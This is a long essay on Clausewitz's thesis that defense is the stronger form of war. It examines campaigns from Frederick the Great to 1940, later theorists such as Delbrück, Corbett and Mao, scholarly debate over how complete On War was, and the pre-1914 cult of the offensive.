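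This answer solves the puzzle, but it weakens one part of Clausewitz's case. An invader who halts and lets the enemy come to him is defending by Clausewitz's definition, yet he may gain very little from it. The strength of defense seems to come more from being at home and prepared than from waiting itself.

An invader does not always end up with a bad defense, either. After retreating from the Marne in September 1914, the German army dug in on French soil and held much of that line for about four years. Railways brought it food, shells and fresh men, so it could manage without help from the inhabitants. The comparison to a bird on a tree fits an army that depends on wagons much better than one supplied by rail.

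### Attacks that won quickly

Some invaders have won before their losses could stop them. In late September 1805 Napoleon crossed the Rhine with roughly 200,000 men, and within a month he had trapped and captured an Austrian army at Ulm. He took Vienna in November. On 2 December he beat the Austrians and Russians at Austerlitz, and Austria made peace later that month.

Napoleon's attack had weakened a great deal by then. He had only about 73,000 men at Austerlitz, fewer than his enemies, because the rest were guarding his flanks and the long road behind him. Another Austrian army was on its way back from Italy, and Prussia was close to joining the war, so the allies only had to wait. Instead they grew impatient and attacked, as Napoleon had encouraged them to, which saved him from his culminating point. He let them advance and then broke through their center.

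The Prussian campaign of 1806 began even better for Napoleon. The French won at Jena and Auerstedt within a week of advancing, and a month later most of the Prussian army had surrendered, along with Magdeburg, a major fortress with more than 20,000 men in it. Clausewitz argues that the attacker loses little in a pursuit like this because a beaten army is disorganized and afraid, so he can chase it at full speed. An army that retreats by choice can turn and fight every day, so he has to follow it cautiously. But the Prussian king escaped to the east, where the Russians joined him, and Napoleon had to fight a hard winter campaign and another battle the following summer before he got peace in July 1807.

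In 1940 Germany defeated France in six weeks. The Germans attacked on 10 May, crossed the Meuse at Sedan three days later and reached the Channel on 20 May, cutting off the best French and British divisions in Belgium. The advance also wore down the German force. General Kleist, who commanded the leading tank force, reported in late May that about half his tanks were out of action. The French had few reserves to take advantage of this because they had sent a whole army toward the Netherlands at the start. France signed an armistice on 22 June.

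Clausewitz expected attackers to grow weaker as they advanced, and all three did, but the defenders collapsed faster. Each defender had placed a large part of his army well forward and lost it within about 250 kilometers of the attacker's starting line, before he could replace it or allies could arrive. Austria and France then chose to make peace while they still had some means of resisting.

Speed also helped feed Napoleon's armies. Clausewitz calculates that a moderately populated district can feed 150,000 soldiers for a day or two. An army that keeps moving therefore finds fresh supplies every evening, while one that stops for several days goes hungry unless it has prepared. The French went hungry in Poland in the winter of 1806, although Clausewitz claims that they marched from the Rhine to the Vistula in this way without ever suffering want. Western and central Germany had enough farms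 and towns to feed an army this way, but most of the country on the road to Moscow did not.

Clausewitz concludes that "no conquest can be finished too soon". Time usually helps the side that lost the first battles, because it may find allies while the victor must maintain his occupation. He rejects the cautious plan of conquering a country in stages, with a rest after each. He says that nobody who wants to cross a wide ditch jumps halfway first. He admits that some states have been conquered gradually, but he thinks far more attackers have failed by trying it.

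The German invasion of the Soviet Union in 1941 shows how much a quick victory depends on the defender. The army that had beaten France used much the same methods and destroyed even larger forces near the frontier, taking millions of prisoners by the end of the year. But the Soviet government refused to give up and raised new armies in the interior. In December the Germans stalled outside Moscow, about 1,000 kilometers from where they had started, and the Soviets drove them back.

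## The negative aim and the need to strike back

An invader who has run out of strength may stay on the land he has taken, or go home and return with a new army, so a defender who has survived the attack still isn't safe. Clausewitz therefore thinks a defender should plan from the start to strike back, and should stay on the defensive only while he is too weak to attack.

Clausewitz argues that a defender must strike back because a negative aim leaves the threat in place. A defender who repels three invasions has gained nothing and suffered losses, while the attacker's country is intact and can supply a fourth army. In Book VI, Chapter 5, Clausewitz says that a defender who has won an important advantage must return the blow while he can, or he exposes himself to "certain destruction". He calls a swift turn to the attack "the flashing sword of vengeance" and the most brilliant part of defense.

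The Austrians missed such a chance at Kolin in June 1757. Marshal Daun held a strong position there and beat Frederick the Great, who left the battlefield with only 18,000 men. Clausewitz thought a more energetic pursuit could have made this one of the most brilliant victories in military history. Daun let the Prussians go, and before the end of the year Frederick had beaten the French at Rossbach and the Austrians at Leuthen.

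In Book VII, Clausewitz goes further and argues that the concept of defense necessarily includes a return blow, while the concept of attack is complete without any defense. Whether he is right depends on what kind of blow he means.

### Three kinds of counterstroke

A defender can strike back within a battle, using the troops he has kept under cover. Clausewitz thinks a defender who wants a decisive victory should always do this. A defender can also drive the invader out of the country, or follow him home and continue the war there.

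Clausewitz argues from the concept of war that a side which only received blows would not be fighting. This supports, at most, the need to strike back in battle. A garrison that shoots down every assault on its walls is fighting, even if it never intends to march out.

The defender aims to keep his country, so whenever the enemy holds part of it, the defender must expel him to achieve that aim.

The case for carrying the war into the enemy's country also rests on the premise that the enemy will otherwise attack again with some chance of success. Clausewitz is inconsistent about this. In Book VI he rejects the view that the real goal of defense is to expel the enemy and that anything further is a separate matter, and he says the idea of revenge must underlie every defense. But he also says that whether defeating the original attack is enough depends on circumstances. In Book VIII he separates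 defenders who are too weak for any important counterstroke from those who defend by choice in order to strike harder later. Only the second group can plan to invade.

Russia had to decide whether to strike back beyond its border in December 1812, when the remains of Napoleon's army left the country. Marshal Kutuzov, the Russian commander, was reluctant to go further with an exhausted army, but Tsar Alexander insisted, and his troops entered Paris in March 1814. Alexander was probably right about the danger from Napoleon, who had a large new army in Germany by the end of April 1813. But Alexander could hardly have reached Paris without Prussia and Austria, so a defender in the same danger without allies might have had to stop at the border.

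A defender who crosses the border becomes an attacker, with all the disadvantages Clausewitz attributes to attack. If he crosses too early, he may waste the strength he saved by defending.

Clausewitz knows that many defenders never struck back, and he explains that the right moment had not yet come. This is a poor answer, because it would explain away any defender who succeeded by defense alone. He needs it to account for Frederick, whose conduct in the last three years of the Seven Years' War looks like a clear exception. Clausewitz suspects that Frederick was still hoping to strike Austria when the war ended.

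### Winning by exhaustion

Clausewitz himself provides the best argument against the need for a counterstroke. In Book I, Chapter 2, he observes that governments often make peace before an enemy has disarmed them, because success looks unlikely or would require too great a sacrifice. The value of a war's political object determines how much a government will sacrifice for it and for how long. Once the sacrifice exceeds that value, the government has to give up the object.

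A defender can wear out a stronger enemy, by which Clausewitz means gradually exhausting the enemy's strength and will. The defender should choose the smallest possible aim, because small aims take the least effort, and the smallest of all is pure resistance. Each act of resistance achieves less than a successful attack would, but it is more likely to succeed, and the defender makes up the difference by prolonging the war. He still has to fight, since he must destroy enough of the enemy's strength to make the enemy give up. Clausewitz thinks this strategy explains a great many cases in which the weak resist the strong.

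In Book VIII, Chapter 8, Clausewitz examines the same reasoning and rejects it as a general aim for defenders. He points out that nothing guarantees that an attacker will stop after a certain number of failures. The defender may wear out first, because he has usually lost land and its resources, and equal losses hurt the weaker side more. If a defender with 60,000 men and an attacker with 100,000 each lose 20,000, the defender's strength falls from 60% of the attacker's to 50%. To improve the ratio, the defender would have to inflict more than 33,000 losses.

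Clausewitz also objects that a defender who only parries will eventually fail to parry. Suppose each campaign gives the attacker a 10% chance of final victory. The defender has a 90% chance of surviving one campaign, but only a 48% chance of surviving seven.

The attacker's side of the calculation shows what exhaustion requires. Let *V* be the value of victory to him, *p* the chance that the next attempt succeeds and *c* its cost. Another attempt is worth making if

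*pV* > *c*

His past losses don't appear in this condition. With *V* = 100, *p* = 10% and *c* = 8, he expects to gain 10 from an attempt that costs 8. After five failures he has spent 40, but the sixth attempt is as attractive as the first. He will stop only if something changes: the cost rises above 10, he runs out of money or men, he comes to value the prize less, or he learns that his chance was never as good as 10%. Since time alone won't make him stop, a defender who wants to exhaust him has to bring about one of these changes.

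The two chapters conflict less than they seem to. Book I explains how exhaustion can end a war, while Book VIII denies that a defender can count on it. The more hopeful account is probably the later one, because it comes from the revised Book I. According to Book VIII, a defender too weak to strike back can realistically hope only for a change in political relations. He may find new allies, or the alliance against him may fall apart.

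### Frederick in the Seven Years' War

Frederick began the war in 1756 by seizing Saxony, mainly to protect Silesia, which he had taken from Austria in the previous decade. By 1757 he was fighting Austria, France, Russia, Sweden and many of the German states, with Britain as his only powerful ally.

Frederick the Great first tried to attack his way out of trouble. In the spring of 1757 he invaded Bohemia before the French and Russians could reach him, but his defeat at Kolin forced him to leave. The next year he besieged Olmütz in Moravia. Clausewitz explains that Frederick didn't expect to keep the fortress and only wanted the Austrians to spend a campaign or two retaking it. That failed too, and Frederick gave up real offensives because they made him weaker relative to his enemies.

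Frederick the Great still fought battles, some of them disastrous. In August 1759 he attacked a Russian and Austrian army at Kunersdorf, near the river Oder, and wrote afterward that he had 3,000 men left out of 48,000. Thousands of stragglers soon returned. For several days little stood between his enemies and Berlin, but they failed to march on it.

For the rest of the war Frederick stayed in a compact area of Saxony and Silesia and moved troops quickly between threatened points. He made small raids when he could but grew steadily more cautious, since even victories weakened him too much. Eventually he stretched his men out in chains of posts. In his letters he looked forward to winter quarters, when the fighting would stop. Clausewitz did not see this as a loss of nerve. He was already defending the king in 1808 against Antoine-Henri Jomini, a Swiss theorist who thought Frederick should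 have been more aggressive (Klauss, *On Defense and Offense*, 2026).

The king's younger brother, Prince Henry, was better at this kind of war. *A Prussian Strategy for Wars of Attrition* (Storring, 2024) describes how he covered wide areas with too few men. He put strong detachments in carefully chosen positions, screened the gaps with irregulars, and kept shifting his units and harassing the enemy. He also talked Frederick out of attacking a strong Austrian position at Zittau. The Austrians had trouble supplying an offensive across the mountains on the Bohemian border and took years to get through. Empress Maria Theresa understood that her larger army could withstand equal losses, so she urged Daun to seek battle and forgave him in advance if he lost. Daun's caution therefore helped Prussia a great deal.

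Even so, Frederick was close to defeat at the end of 1761. The Austrians had captured Schweidnitz, an important fortress in Silesia, and the Russians had taken the port of Kolberg on the Baltic. Then, in January 1762, Empress Elizabeth of Russia died. Her successor, Peter III, admired Frederick so much that he made peace and sent a Russian army to help him. Sweden made peace as well. Peter's wife, Catherine, overthrew him that summer and recalled the troops, but she didn't rejoin the war.

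The Prussians could now strike back. Frederick retook Schweidnitz, and on 29 October Henry attacked at Freiberg in Saxony and broke the enemy's position in the mountains. Storring adds that Austria was nearly bankrupt by then. Austria made peace in February 1763, and Frederick kept Silesia but gave back Saxony.

In Book I, Clausewitz credits this result to Frederick's careful use of his strength, which showed the allies that the war would take far more effort than they had expected. He doesn't mention Elizabeth's death there, which makes exhaustion look more reliable than it was. Austria was running out of money while Prussia was running out of men and land, and nothing suggests that Austria would have collapsed first if Russia had stayed in the war.

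Frederick owed his survival only partly to luck. Elizabeth had been ill for years and her heir openly sympathized with Frederick, so each time he held out until winter, he gained another chance of rescue. His defense kept an army in the field that could take advantage of a change of ruler, but he couldn't control when that change came. The case therefore fits the argument of Book VIII, in which a weak defender waits for his enemies' alliance to break up, better than that of Book I.

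Frederick's war also counts against the claim that a defender must carry the war into the enemy's country. Prussia's attacks in 1762 recovered lost ground, and Austria made peace without another Prussian conquest of Bohemia. Clausewitz has a partial answer, since he thinks Frederick would have invaded again once the other powers stopped fighting him. If the Austrians expected that too, the threat of a counterstroke may have had the same effect as a real one.

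### Delbrück, Corbett and Mao

The German historian Hans Delbrück turned Clausewitz's scattered remarks on exhaustion into a theory. According to the Marine Corps Association's *Annihilation vs. Attrition*, he argued in 1920 that Clausewitz's two kinds of war aim were two strategies, one to overthrow the enemy and the other to exhaust him until he accepts a negotiated peace. According to War Room, the US Army War College's online journal, Delbrück's strategy of overthrow has a single pole, battle, while his strategy of exhaustion has two, battle and maneuver, and the general moves between them as circumstances require. Delbrück counted Napoleon among the strategists of overthrow and Frederick the Great among those of exhaustion.

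Outraged historians on the German general staff replied that Frederick had sought decisive battles, such as those against the French at Rossbach and the Austrians at Leuthen. The American Interest's *The Strategic Consequences of the World War* (2014) argues that the two sides were discussing different things, because Delbrück was describing how Frederick fought the war and the staff historians were describing how he fought his campaigns. That seems right, but Leuthen is still a problem for Delbrück. Frederick won a crushing victory there for the limited purpose of keeping Silesia, so a war's aim doesn't determine how a general will pursue it.

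Attackers can use exhaustion as well as defenders, as Maria Theresa's instructions to Daun show. It helps the defender when the attacker loses more in each attempt than he can bear, and the attacker when he can replace his losses and the defender can't.

In *Some Principles of Maritime Strategy*, the British naval historian Julian Corbett takes up Clausewitz's point that a defender must strike back. He calls counterattack "the soul of defence" and says a good defender waits alertly for the enemy to expose himself. A fleet that lets itself be blockaded in port may usefully occupy the enemy's ships for a short time, but it eventually loses the ability to attack. Yet Corbett rejects the maxim that attack is the best defense. He notes that in 1905 the Japanese fleet waited in its own waters for a Russian fleet from the Baltic and won the most decisive naval victory on record.

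Corbett also adopted Clausewitz's distinction between limited and unlimited wars, which depends on how much each side will sacrifice for the object. Japan's war with Russia shows why this matters to a defender. Japan had a negative aim, to keep Russia out of Korea, but could achieve it effectively only by taking Korea. Russia then had to attack. It made peace while it still had a large army in Manchuria, because Korea was not worth more fighting. If Japan had threatened Moscow, the same losses would probably not have been enough to make Russia stop.

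Mao Zedong, the Chinese Communist leader, applied similar ideas to a much weaker defender. In *On Protracted War* (Mao, 1938), lectures he gave less than a year after Japan's full-scale invasion of China, he argued that China could win a long war. He expected a defensive stage, then a stalemate, then a counteroffensive. Wang stresses in *Mao Zedong's Important Thesis on the Strategic Stalemate Stage of the War* that Mao considered the stalemate the hardest period and the one when the balance would shift in China's favor.

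Mao adds a third stage to Clausewitz's two, and it matters because his defender works to change the balance instead of just waiting for it to change. An essay from the same month, reprinted in Mao's *Selected Military Writings* (1963), recommends offensives within the defensive and quick battles within a long war. Klauss explains that these local attacks are meant to shift the balance until a general offensive becomes possible. Mao warned against commanders who retreat for too long because they overrate the enemy, and against those who attack too soon.

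The war with Japan followed only part of this plan. The Japanese advance stalled, but Japan still launched a huge offensive in China in 1944. China, like Frederick, held out long enough for events elsewhere to save it. Japan surrendered in 1945 after the United States had destroyed its navy and bombed its cities and the Soviet Union had invaded Manchuria.

### When survival is enough

Klauss concludes that a weaker side whose only aim is to survive is under no pressure to change its strategy. This is true as long as the attacker is likely to give up before one of his attempts succeeds. Suppose that each year the attacker has a chance *p* of final victory, and that if the defender survives, there is a chance *q* that the threat ends that winter because the attacker gives up or loses his allies. The chance that the defender outlasts the threat is

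*S* = (1 − *p*)*q* / [1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)]

With *p* = 10% and *q* = 15%, *S* is about 57%. If the defender cuts *p*, the yearly risk of defeat, to 1%, *S* rises to 94%. But if *q* is zero, meaning the attacker will never stop, *S* is also zero, however small *p* is.

A defender can roughly judge whether to launch a counterstroke by comparing his chances of survival with and without it. Suppose a counterstroke would end the threat permanently but had a 20% chance of ruining him, leaving an 80% chance of survival. He should strike if his chance of outlasting the threat without striking is 57%, but not if it is 94%.

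The time and resources an attempt takes determine how often the attacker can try. England defeated the Spanish Armada in 1588, but Spain sent large fleets again in 1596 and 1597, and storms turned both back. Spain needed years to prepare each major attempt. By contrast, an attacker who can make fifty attempts a year has about a 39% chance of winning within the year, even if each attempt has only a 1% chance of success.

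The defender's position also depends on whether he can recover from a failure. Russia lost Moscow in 1812 and went on fighting because it still had an army and vast territory. Athens had less room for error in its long war with Sparta, which began in 431 BC. Its leader Pericles, another of Delbrück's strategists of exhaustion, kept the citizens behind the city's walls, refused to fight the Spartan army and relied on the fleet to bring in food. Klauss notes that only an equal naval power could seriously threaten this arrangement. Athens survived repeated invasions of its countryside, a plague and the loss of a huge expedition to Sicily. But in 405 BC the Spartans captured almost its entire fleet in one afternoon. Athens had no money to build another, and hunger forced it to surrender the following spring.

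## Is the superiority general, or does it depend on politics?

Clausewitz says that defense is stronger "in itself", but defenders sometimes owe their advantage to politics. Frederick the Great survived because the alliance against him broke up, and many Spanish farmers fought because they had land to lose. Scholars disagree about whether Clausewitz proved his claim or only showed that some states are well placed to defend themselves.

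Clausewitz writes that the superiority of defense "lies completely in the nature of the thing" and that experience has confirmed it a thousand times. The first chapter of Book VI gives a short proof on each of these grounds.

### The proof from logic

The first proof assumes that attack is the stronger form and derives something absurd:

1. Attack has the greater aim, because a conquest adds to the conqueror's means and a successful defense doesn't.
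2. No sensible general chooses a form of fighting that is weaker and also has the smaller aim.
3. If attack were stronger, defense would be weaker and have the smaller aim, so nobody would ever defend.
4. Generals often defend.
5. Therefore attack is not the stronger form.

The same reasoning rules out a tie, since a general who had equal chances either way would choose the greater aim.

Let *a* and *d* be a general's chances of success if he attacks or defends, and let *A* and *D* be what each success is worth to him. If nothing else matters to him, he defends only when *dD* > *aA*, or

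*d*/*a* > *A*/*D*

A leader who values a conquest more than keeping what he has will defend only if defense is more likely to succeed than attack. Suppose a conquest is worth 10 to him, keeping what he has is worth 6, and an attack has a 40% chance of success. He will defend only if defense has a better than 67% chance.

But this applies only to situations in which generals chose to defend. When a general attacks, we learn that *d*/*a* was below *A*/*D*, which could be true whether defense was stronger or weaker there. The proof therefore shows that defense is sometimes stronger, while Clausewitz concludes that it is stronger without qualification.

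The proof also ignores the losses from failure. Suppose an attack has a 60% chance of gaining 10 and a 40% chance of losing 20, while defense has a 50% chance of losing nothing and a 50% chance of losing 2. On average, the attack loses 2 and the defense loses 1. A sensible general would defend, although his attack was more likely to succeed. Clausewitz could reply that a form of fighting is stronger if failure does less harm, but then "stronger" would no longer mean that the same troops can resist more than they could overcome.

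Governments also have political reasons to wait. On the morning of 6 October 1973, a few hours before Egypt and Syria attacked, Israel's chief of staff asked for permission to bomb first. Prime Minister Golda Meir refused, largely because she feared that Israel would lose American support if it started the war. Clausewitz could count this support as one of the strengths of defense, since he includes allies among them. But Israel had it because of its relations with Washington, and another state in the same military position might not have had it.

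### The proof from the practice of generals

For his second proof, Clausewitz considers a state fighting in two theaters of war. He says it is unheard of for anyone to attack in one with the weaker army and defend in the other with the stronger. Generals everywhere have done the reverse, although they would rather attack. He concludes that they must believe defense is the stronger form, since they assign it to the weaker army.

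This seems to conflict with his remark that most people believed the opposite. But he blames superficial writers for that opinion, and he thinks a general's arrangements are better evidence of the general's beliefs than books are.

There is at least one good counterexample, from after Clausewitz's death. In the spring of 1862, the main Confederate army defended Richmond while Stonewall Jackson attacked in the Shenandoah Valley with about 17,000 men. Jackson's enemies in the valley greatly outnumbered him, but he beat their separate forces one at a time and kept reinforcements away from Richmond. Jackson's attack served a defensive purpose, so it is only a limited challenge to Clausewitz's view of war, but it shows that a practice Clausewitz called universal has exceptions.

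Most generals probably follow the practice, but they may have a different reason. Suppose a general has 100,000 men and faces 50,000 in each of two theaters. He sends 70,000 to win a decisive battle in one and leaves 30,000 in the other. The smaller army is outnumbered, but it only has to avoid defeat until the larger one has won. The general has to believe that delaying an enemy is easier than beating him, but not that 30,000 men would win more battles by defending than by attacking.

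Even if generals believe that defense is stronger, they could be wrong. Their opinion deserves some weight, because a commander who misjudges the strength of defense may lose his army. But if almost nobody attacks with the weaker army, generals seldom find out how such an attack would turn out. The logical proof has the same weakness, since it assumes that generals who chose to defend had judged their chances correctly. Clausewitz thought that most generals were too cautious.

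### How finished was Book VI?

The two proofs are too thin to establish the claim, so Clausewitz's case depends on the detailed arguments in the rest of Book VI. Scholars have argued for years about how close to complete *On War* was when Clausewitz stopped writing in the spring of 1830 (Donker 2015, *Clausewitz in Breda, Koblenz en Berlijn*). Gardner (2010), in a review of *Decoding Clausewitz*, describes the usual view that Clausewitz died before he had revised the whole book to his satisfaction, so large parts present his ideas in an early form. People who hold this view tend to interpret the rest of the book in light of its first chapter.

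The French thinker Raymond Aron and the historian Peter Paret both considered *On War* unfinished. Kiesling (2010), in another review of *Decoding Clausewitz*, writes that Paret thought a final version would have said more about the political nature of war and the difference between limited and absolute war.

The Israeli historian Azar Gat thought the book was much closer to completion. He argued that Clausewitz wrote the undated note, which editors had placed around 1830, before the note of July 1827. If so, Clausewitz had several more years to work on the book after calling Book VI "a mere essay". Bassford (2022), in *Clausewitz's Categories of War and the Supersession of 'Absolute War'*, agrees that parts of the undated note seem much older than 1830.

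Dating Clausewitz's undated note earlier gives little reason to treat Book VI as finished. In July 1827 he still planned to revise Book VI only after finishing Book VIII, and he never got that far. If the note is earlier, so is its statement that the strength of defense is evident. A reader who trusts only the finished first chapter will find the thesis that defense is stronger repeated there, but without the proof.

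Gat also believed that Clausewitz went through a crisis in 1827, when he suddenly realized that war is an expression of politics. On that view, Clausewitz wrote Book VI before he understood the connection. Bassford rejects this because politics is already prominent in Clausewitz's much earlier writings, including one from about 1804. He recommends a 2014 dissertation by Anders Palmgren, a Swedish officer, which also finds no fundamental turning point. Bassford thinks the ideas about defense and attack look fully developed, though he doesn't accept that the whole book was nearly finished.

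Newly found papers may help to settle the dates. *The Genesis of Clausewitz's On War Reconsidered* (Donker, 2016) discusses two manuscripts from the papers of Werner Hahlweg, a German editor of *On War*, and a little-known set of Clausewitz's aphorisms. A military journal printed the 177 aphorisms between 1833 and 1835. They may be extracts from a nearly final text of the book, but Donker suspects they come from a much older manuscript, and Bassford finds this probable. If so, comparing the aphorisms with the book could show which ideas Clausewitz kept as he rewrote it.

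Clausewitz planned to revise *On War* to distinguish wars of overthrow from wars for frontier land, a distinction that matters a good deal to his argument about defense. When an invader threatens to destroy a state, its people are more likely to take up arms, and other governments are more likely to intervene, than when he wants only a border district. A revised Book VI would probably have had to explain which of the defender's advantages apply in each kind of war.

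### Sumida's case for a general claim

The American historian Jon Sumida argues that *On War* is complete enough to show what Clausewitz thought, and that the strength of defense is one of its two main ideas. The other is a method for training commanders, in which they work through the difficult decisions of past generals and use theory to fill gaps in the record. In *The Clausewitz Problem*, a summary of his book *Decoding Clausewitz*, Sumida says that Clausewitz wanted to strengthen Prussia's resolve in case France attacked again. Prussia's army might lose at first, as it had in 1806, but Spain and Russia had shown that a defender could prolong a war against a much stronger enemy.

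In Sumida's account, political considerations shape every war and restrict the attacker more than the defender. An offensive takes more effort to sustain, so the attacker's government usually faces a political crisis over that effort first. It then reduces its demands, and the war ends. The difference is greatest when the attacker wants to destroy the defender's sovereignty, because the defender is then fighting for his existence and the attacker only for gain. Sumida concludes that in such wars the two sides' determination matters more than their military strength. He says Clausewitz developed these ideas with Prussia and France in mind but considered them valid for any situation.

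According to an article in Small Wars Journal, Clausewitz's intentions are hard to recover from his work because he often avoided taking an intellectual or political position. This makes Sumida's explanation of Clausewitz's motives less certain, though the explanation fits Clausewitz's service after 1806 well.

Sumida bases part of his case on how much space Clausewitz gives to defense. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because many of the chapters in Book VI are technical, with advice on swamps, forests and river crossings. Sumida himself recommends only ten of the book's thirty chapters to officers short of time. His short list also omits Chapter 8 of Book VIII, where Clausewitz denies that a weak defender can count on wearing out his enemy. That chapter is a problem for Sumida's view that such a defender can still get favorable terms by prolonging the war.

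Kiesling finds much of Sumida's book convincing and credits him with noticing how often Book VII, on attack, mentions the defender's advantages. But she points out that large parts of *On War* concern neither defense nor the training of commanders. She also asks why Clausewitz, if his message was so definite, wrote a book that almost everyone misread.

Sumida's contrast between a defender fighting for existence and an attacker fighting for gain also has exceptions. Frederick invaded Saxony in 1756 because he thought his own state was in danger, and colonial powers have defended territory they did not need for their survival. An attacker can also weaken the defender's motive by demanding less. Austria could make peace in 1805 because Napoleon took several of its provinces but left the rest of the empire intact. Sumida adds that an attacker's civilians cannot match the help that armed inhabitants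 give a defender. An attacker's civilians can't ambush convoys in an unfamiliar country, but they can serve in the invading army, as French conscripts did after 1793.

### A political theory of defense

*Righteous Resistance* (2025), an article in *War in History*, disputes Clausewitz's claim that defense is stronger "in itself". It accepts that he repeatedly calls defense the stronger form of war, but argues that his substantive arguments tend to show that the merits of defense depend largely on the defender's political circumstances. On this reading, he has not proved that defense is inherently superior.

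His own reasons are a good test of this view. Most of them need some help from politics, but they need different amounts:

| Advantage of the defender | What politics has to supply | What is left without it |
|---|---|---|
| Unused time | A government that doesn't give in before the delay helps | The attacker still lacks what he came for |
| Ground | Freedom to choose where to fight | Slopes and cover still help troops who stay in place |
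| Fortresses and prepared positions | Money, and leaders who act before the war | Whatever the troops can dig after it starts |
| The attacker's loss of strength | A government that fights on after losing provinces | The attacker still has to leave garrisons and guard his roads |
| Popular resistance | People who prefer their government to the invader | Almost nothing |
| Allies | Other states that would suffer from the defender's defeat | Nothing |

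The article's thesis fits whole wars better than single battles. A battalion behind a ridge has cover regardless of its government's popularity, but in a long war the defender's advantages depend much more on whether his state holds together and whether others want it to survive. The best evidence is the contrast between Spain's resistance to the French in 1808 and its welcome of them in 1823.

Sumida agrees with much of this. He says the attacker can't force a decision by battle "given the defender's will to resist at all costs", which is a political condition. The disagreement is about how often defenders meet it. If most of them do, defense could usually be stronger without being inherently stronger. Similarly, the occupant of a disputed house has an advantage only where the courts protect him.

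Politics plays no part in Clausewitz's comparison of attack and defense in battle. His defenders could also object that he treats war as a continuation of policy, so he would never have asked how strong defense is apart from politics. This is a fair point about his theory as a whole, but not about that comparison.

### What would refute the claim

If the claim is a truth about concepts, no number of lost battles could refute it. Its core is that the side in possession keeps what it has when nothing is decided. Suppose two equal armies fight, and the battle is undecided with probability *u*. Otherwise each is equally likely to win. The defender keeps his land unless he loses, so his chance of success is

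(1 + *u*)/2

If a battle has a 20% chance of ending without a winner (*u* = 20%), the defender has a 60% chance of success. If it always produces a winner (*u* = 0), his chance is 50%, the same as the attacker's. Defense is no easier in that case, and one consistent example is enough to refute a conceptual claim. Defense can even be harder. If two duelists each have one shot that cannot miss, the one who waits is worse off.

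Clausewitz probably wouldn't have been satisfied with a conceptual truth. In his introduction he says his propositions rest on experience or on the concept of war. He warns against carrying deductions too far, which he compares to working out the shape of an ear of corn from the chemistry of the grain when one could look at one in the field.

As an empirical claim, the thesis is that defenders usually do better than attackers with equal means. Refuting it would take a large, fair sample in which equally strong attackers did just as well. Supporters more often collect examples. *Clausewitz as Counterpuncher* briefly surveys some major wars of the past two centuries and finds that it is generally best to absorb the enemy's strongest blow and then hit back. This supports defense followed by a counterstroke, but a brief survey can easily leave out defenders who never recovered from the first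 blow. Bright (2025), in *Theory to Reality*, treats defensive operations as confirmation of the theory, but successful defenses alone can't show how often equally strong attackers succeed. Clausewitz knew of contrary evidence. An essay in Military Strategy Magazine describes him as trying to explain how defense could be stronger when Napoleon's aggressive methods had proved superior to those of the eighteenth century.

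The claim can also be made conditional, so that defense is stronger when a state has a working government, a willing population, a prepared army and friends abroad. This version fits most of Book VI, but it drops Clausewitz's claim that defense is stronger "in itself". It would be less plausible if defenders who met these conditions regularly lost to attackers no stronger than themselves, or if defenders who lacked them did just as well.

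France in 1940 is an awkward case for the conditional claim. It had an elected government, a powerful ally, expensive fortifications and months of warning. The Allies had about as many divisions as the Germans and more tanks, yet France surrendered after six weeks. One defeat can't refute a claim about what usually happens. Some writers have blamed political divisions for the collapse, which would mean that France failed to meet the conditions. But they would have to show that an observer could have reached the same judgment before the Germans attacked.

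## How armies before 1914 read Clausewitz

More officers read *On War* in the decades before the First World War than in any earlier period, but most of them ignored or rejected its argument about defense. They admired what Clausewitz wrote about battle and courage, while their armies prepared to attack.

Clausewitz owed much of this fame to Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the Prussian general staff who defeated Austria in 1866 and France in 1870. Michael Howard's short introduction, *Clausewitz*, quotes an 1867 survey that called Clausewitz "well-known but little read". Moltke then made it known that only Homer and the Bible had influenced him as much as Clausewitz had. A new French translation came out in the 1880s, a fifth German edition in 1905, and a new printing of Graham's English version in 1908.

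In his introduction to the English edition of Clausewitz's *On War*, Colonel F. N. Maude called the book "the ultimate foundation" of every drill regulation in Europe except Britain's. But he also denied that any army, even the Prussian, had conscientiously studied and understood it. The second claim is the more accurate description of how armies read Clausewitz on defense.

### The cult of the offensive

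Historians use the phrase "cult of the offensive" for the belief, common in European general staffs from about 1890 to 1914, that attackers held the advantage. Joseph Joffre, who commanded the French army in 1914, wrote of such a cult in his memoirs. Van Evera (1984) argues in *The Cult of the Offensive* that this belief was a principal cause of the war. Political scientists have since drawn a general theory from the case.

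The belief is puzzling because weapons had changed in the defender's favor. Infantry now had magazine rifles and machine guns, and could put barbed wire in front of their trenches. At Plevna in 1877, Ottoman troops behind earthworks repelled three Russian assaults. The Boers did much the same to the British in several battles of 1899. Van Evera thinks Europeans largely overlooked these lessons.

Joffre declared in 1912 that the French army "no longer knows any other law than the offensive". R. C. B. Haking, a British general, was as sure that the offensive would win as he was that there was a sun in the heavens. Some Belgian officers even wanted their small army to attack so that the great powers wouldn't ignore it.

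German leaders also discounted the help that Clausewitz expected a defender to get from other states. Van Evera shows that many of them thought neutrals would side with a strong attacker or stay out of his way. Foreign Secretary Jagow hoped that the German fleet would make Britain hesitate to protect France. Moltke's nephew, the younger Helmuth von Moltke, who was chief of staff in 1914, hoped that Belgium would come to terms once it saw how serious its position was. Belgium fought, and Britain declared war on the day German troops crossed the Belgian border.

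### Dealing with an awkward doctrine

Clausewitz's biographer Rudolf von Caemmerer wrote in 1905 that opposition to the claim that defense is the stronger form of war "never ceases". According to Howard, strategists found the doctrine embarrassing.

The elder Moltke accepted Clausewitz's claim that defense is stronger when it came to battles. In the 1860s he developed a way to combine strategic attack with tactical defense: an army invades, takes up a position the enemy can't ignore, and lets the enemy advance into the fire of its breech-loading rifles. His generals often attacked anyway. At Gravelotte in August 1870, about 190,000 Germans assaulted some 110,000 French in good positions and lost roughly 20,000 men, compared with roughly 12,000 French losses. In his later plans for a two-front war, Moltke intended to begin on the defensive against France. He never fully adopted Clausewitz's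 claim, but he took it more seriously than his successors did.

Colmar von der Goltz, the most widely read German military writer of his time, rejected the claim that defense is stronger. "He who stays on the defensive does not make war, he endures it," he wrote in *The Nation in Arms* (1883). He argued that the claim contradicted Clausewitz's teaching about destroying the enemy, and that Clausewitz would have dropped it if he had lived to revise *On War*. Clausewitz probably would not have dropped it, because he kept it in the one chapter he considered finished. It also doesn't contradict his teaching, since his defender waits in order to destroy the enemy on better terms.

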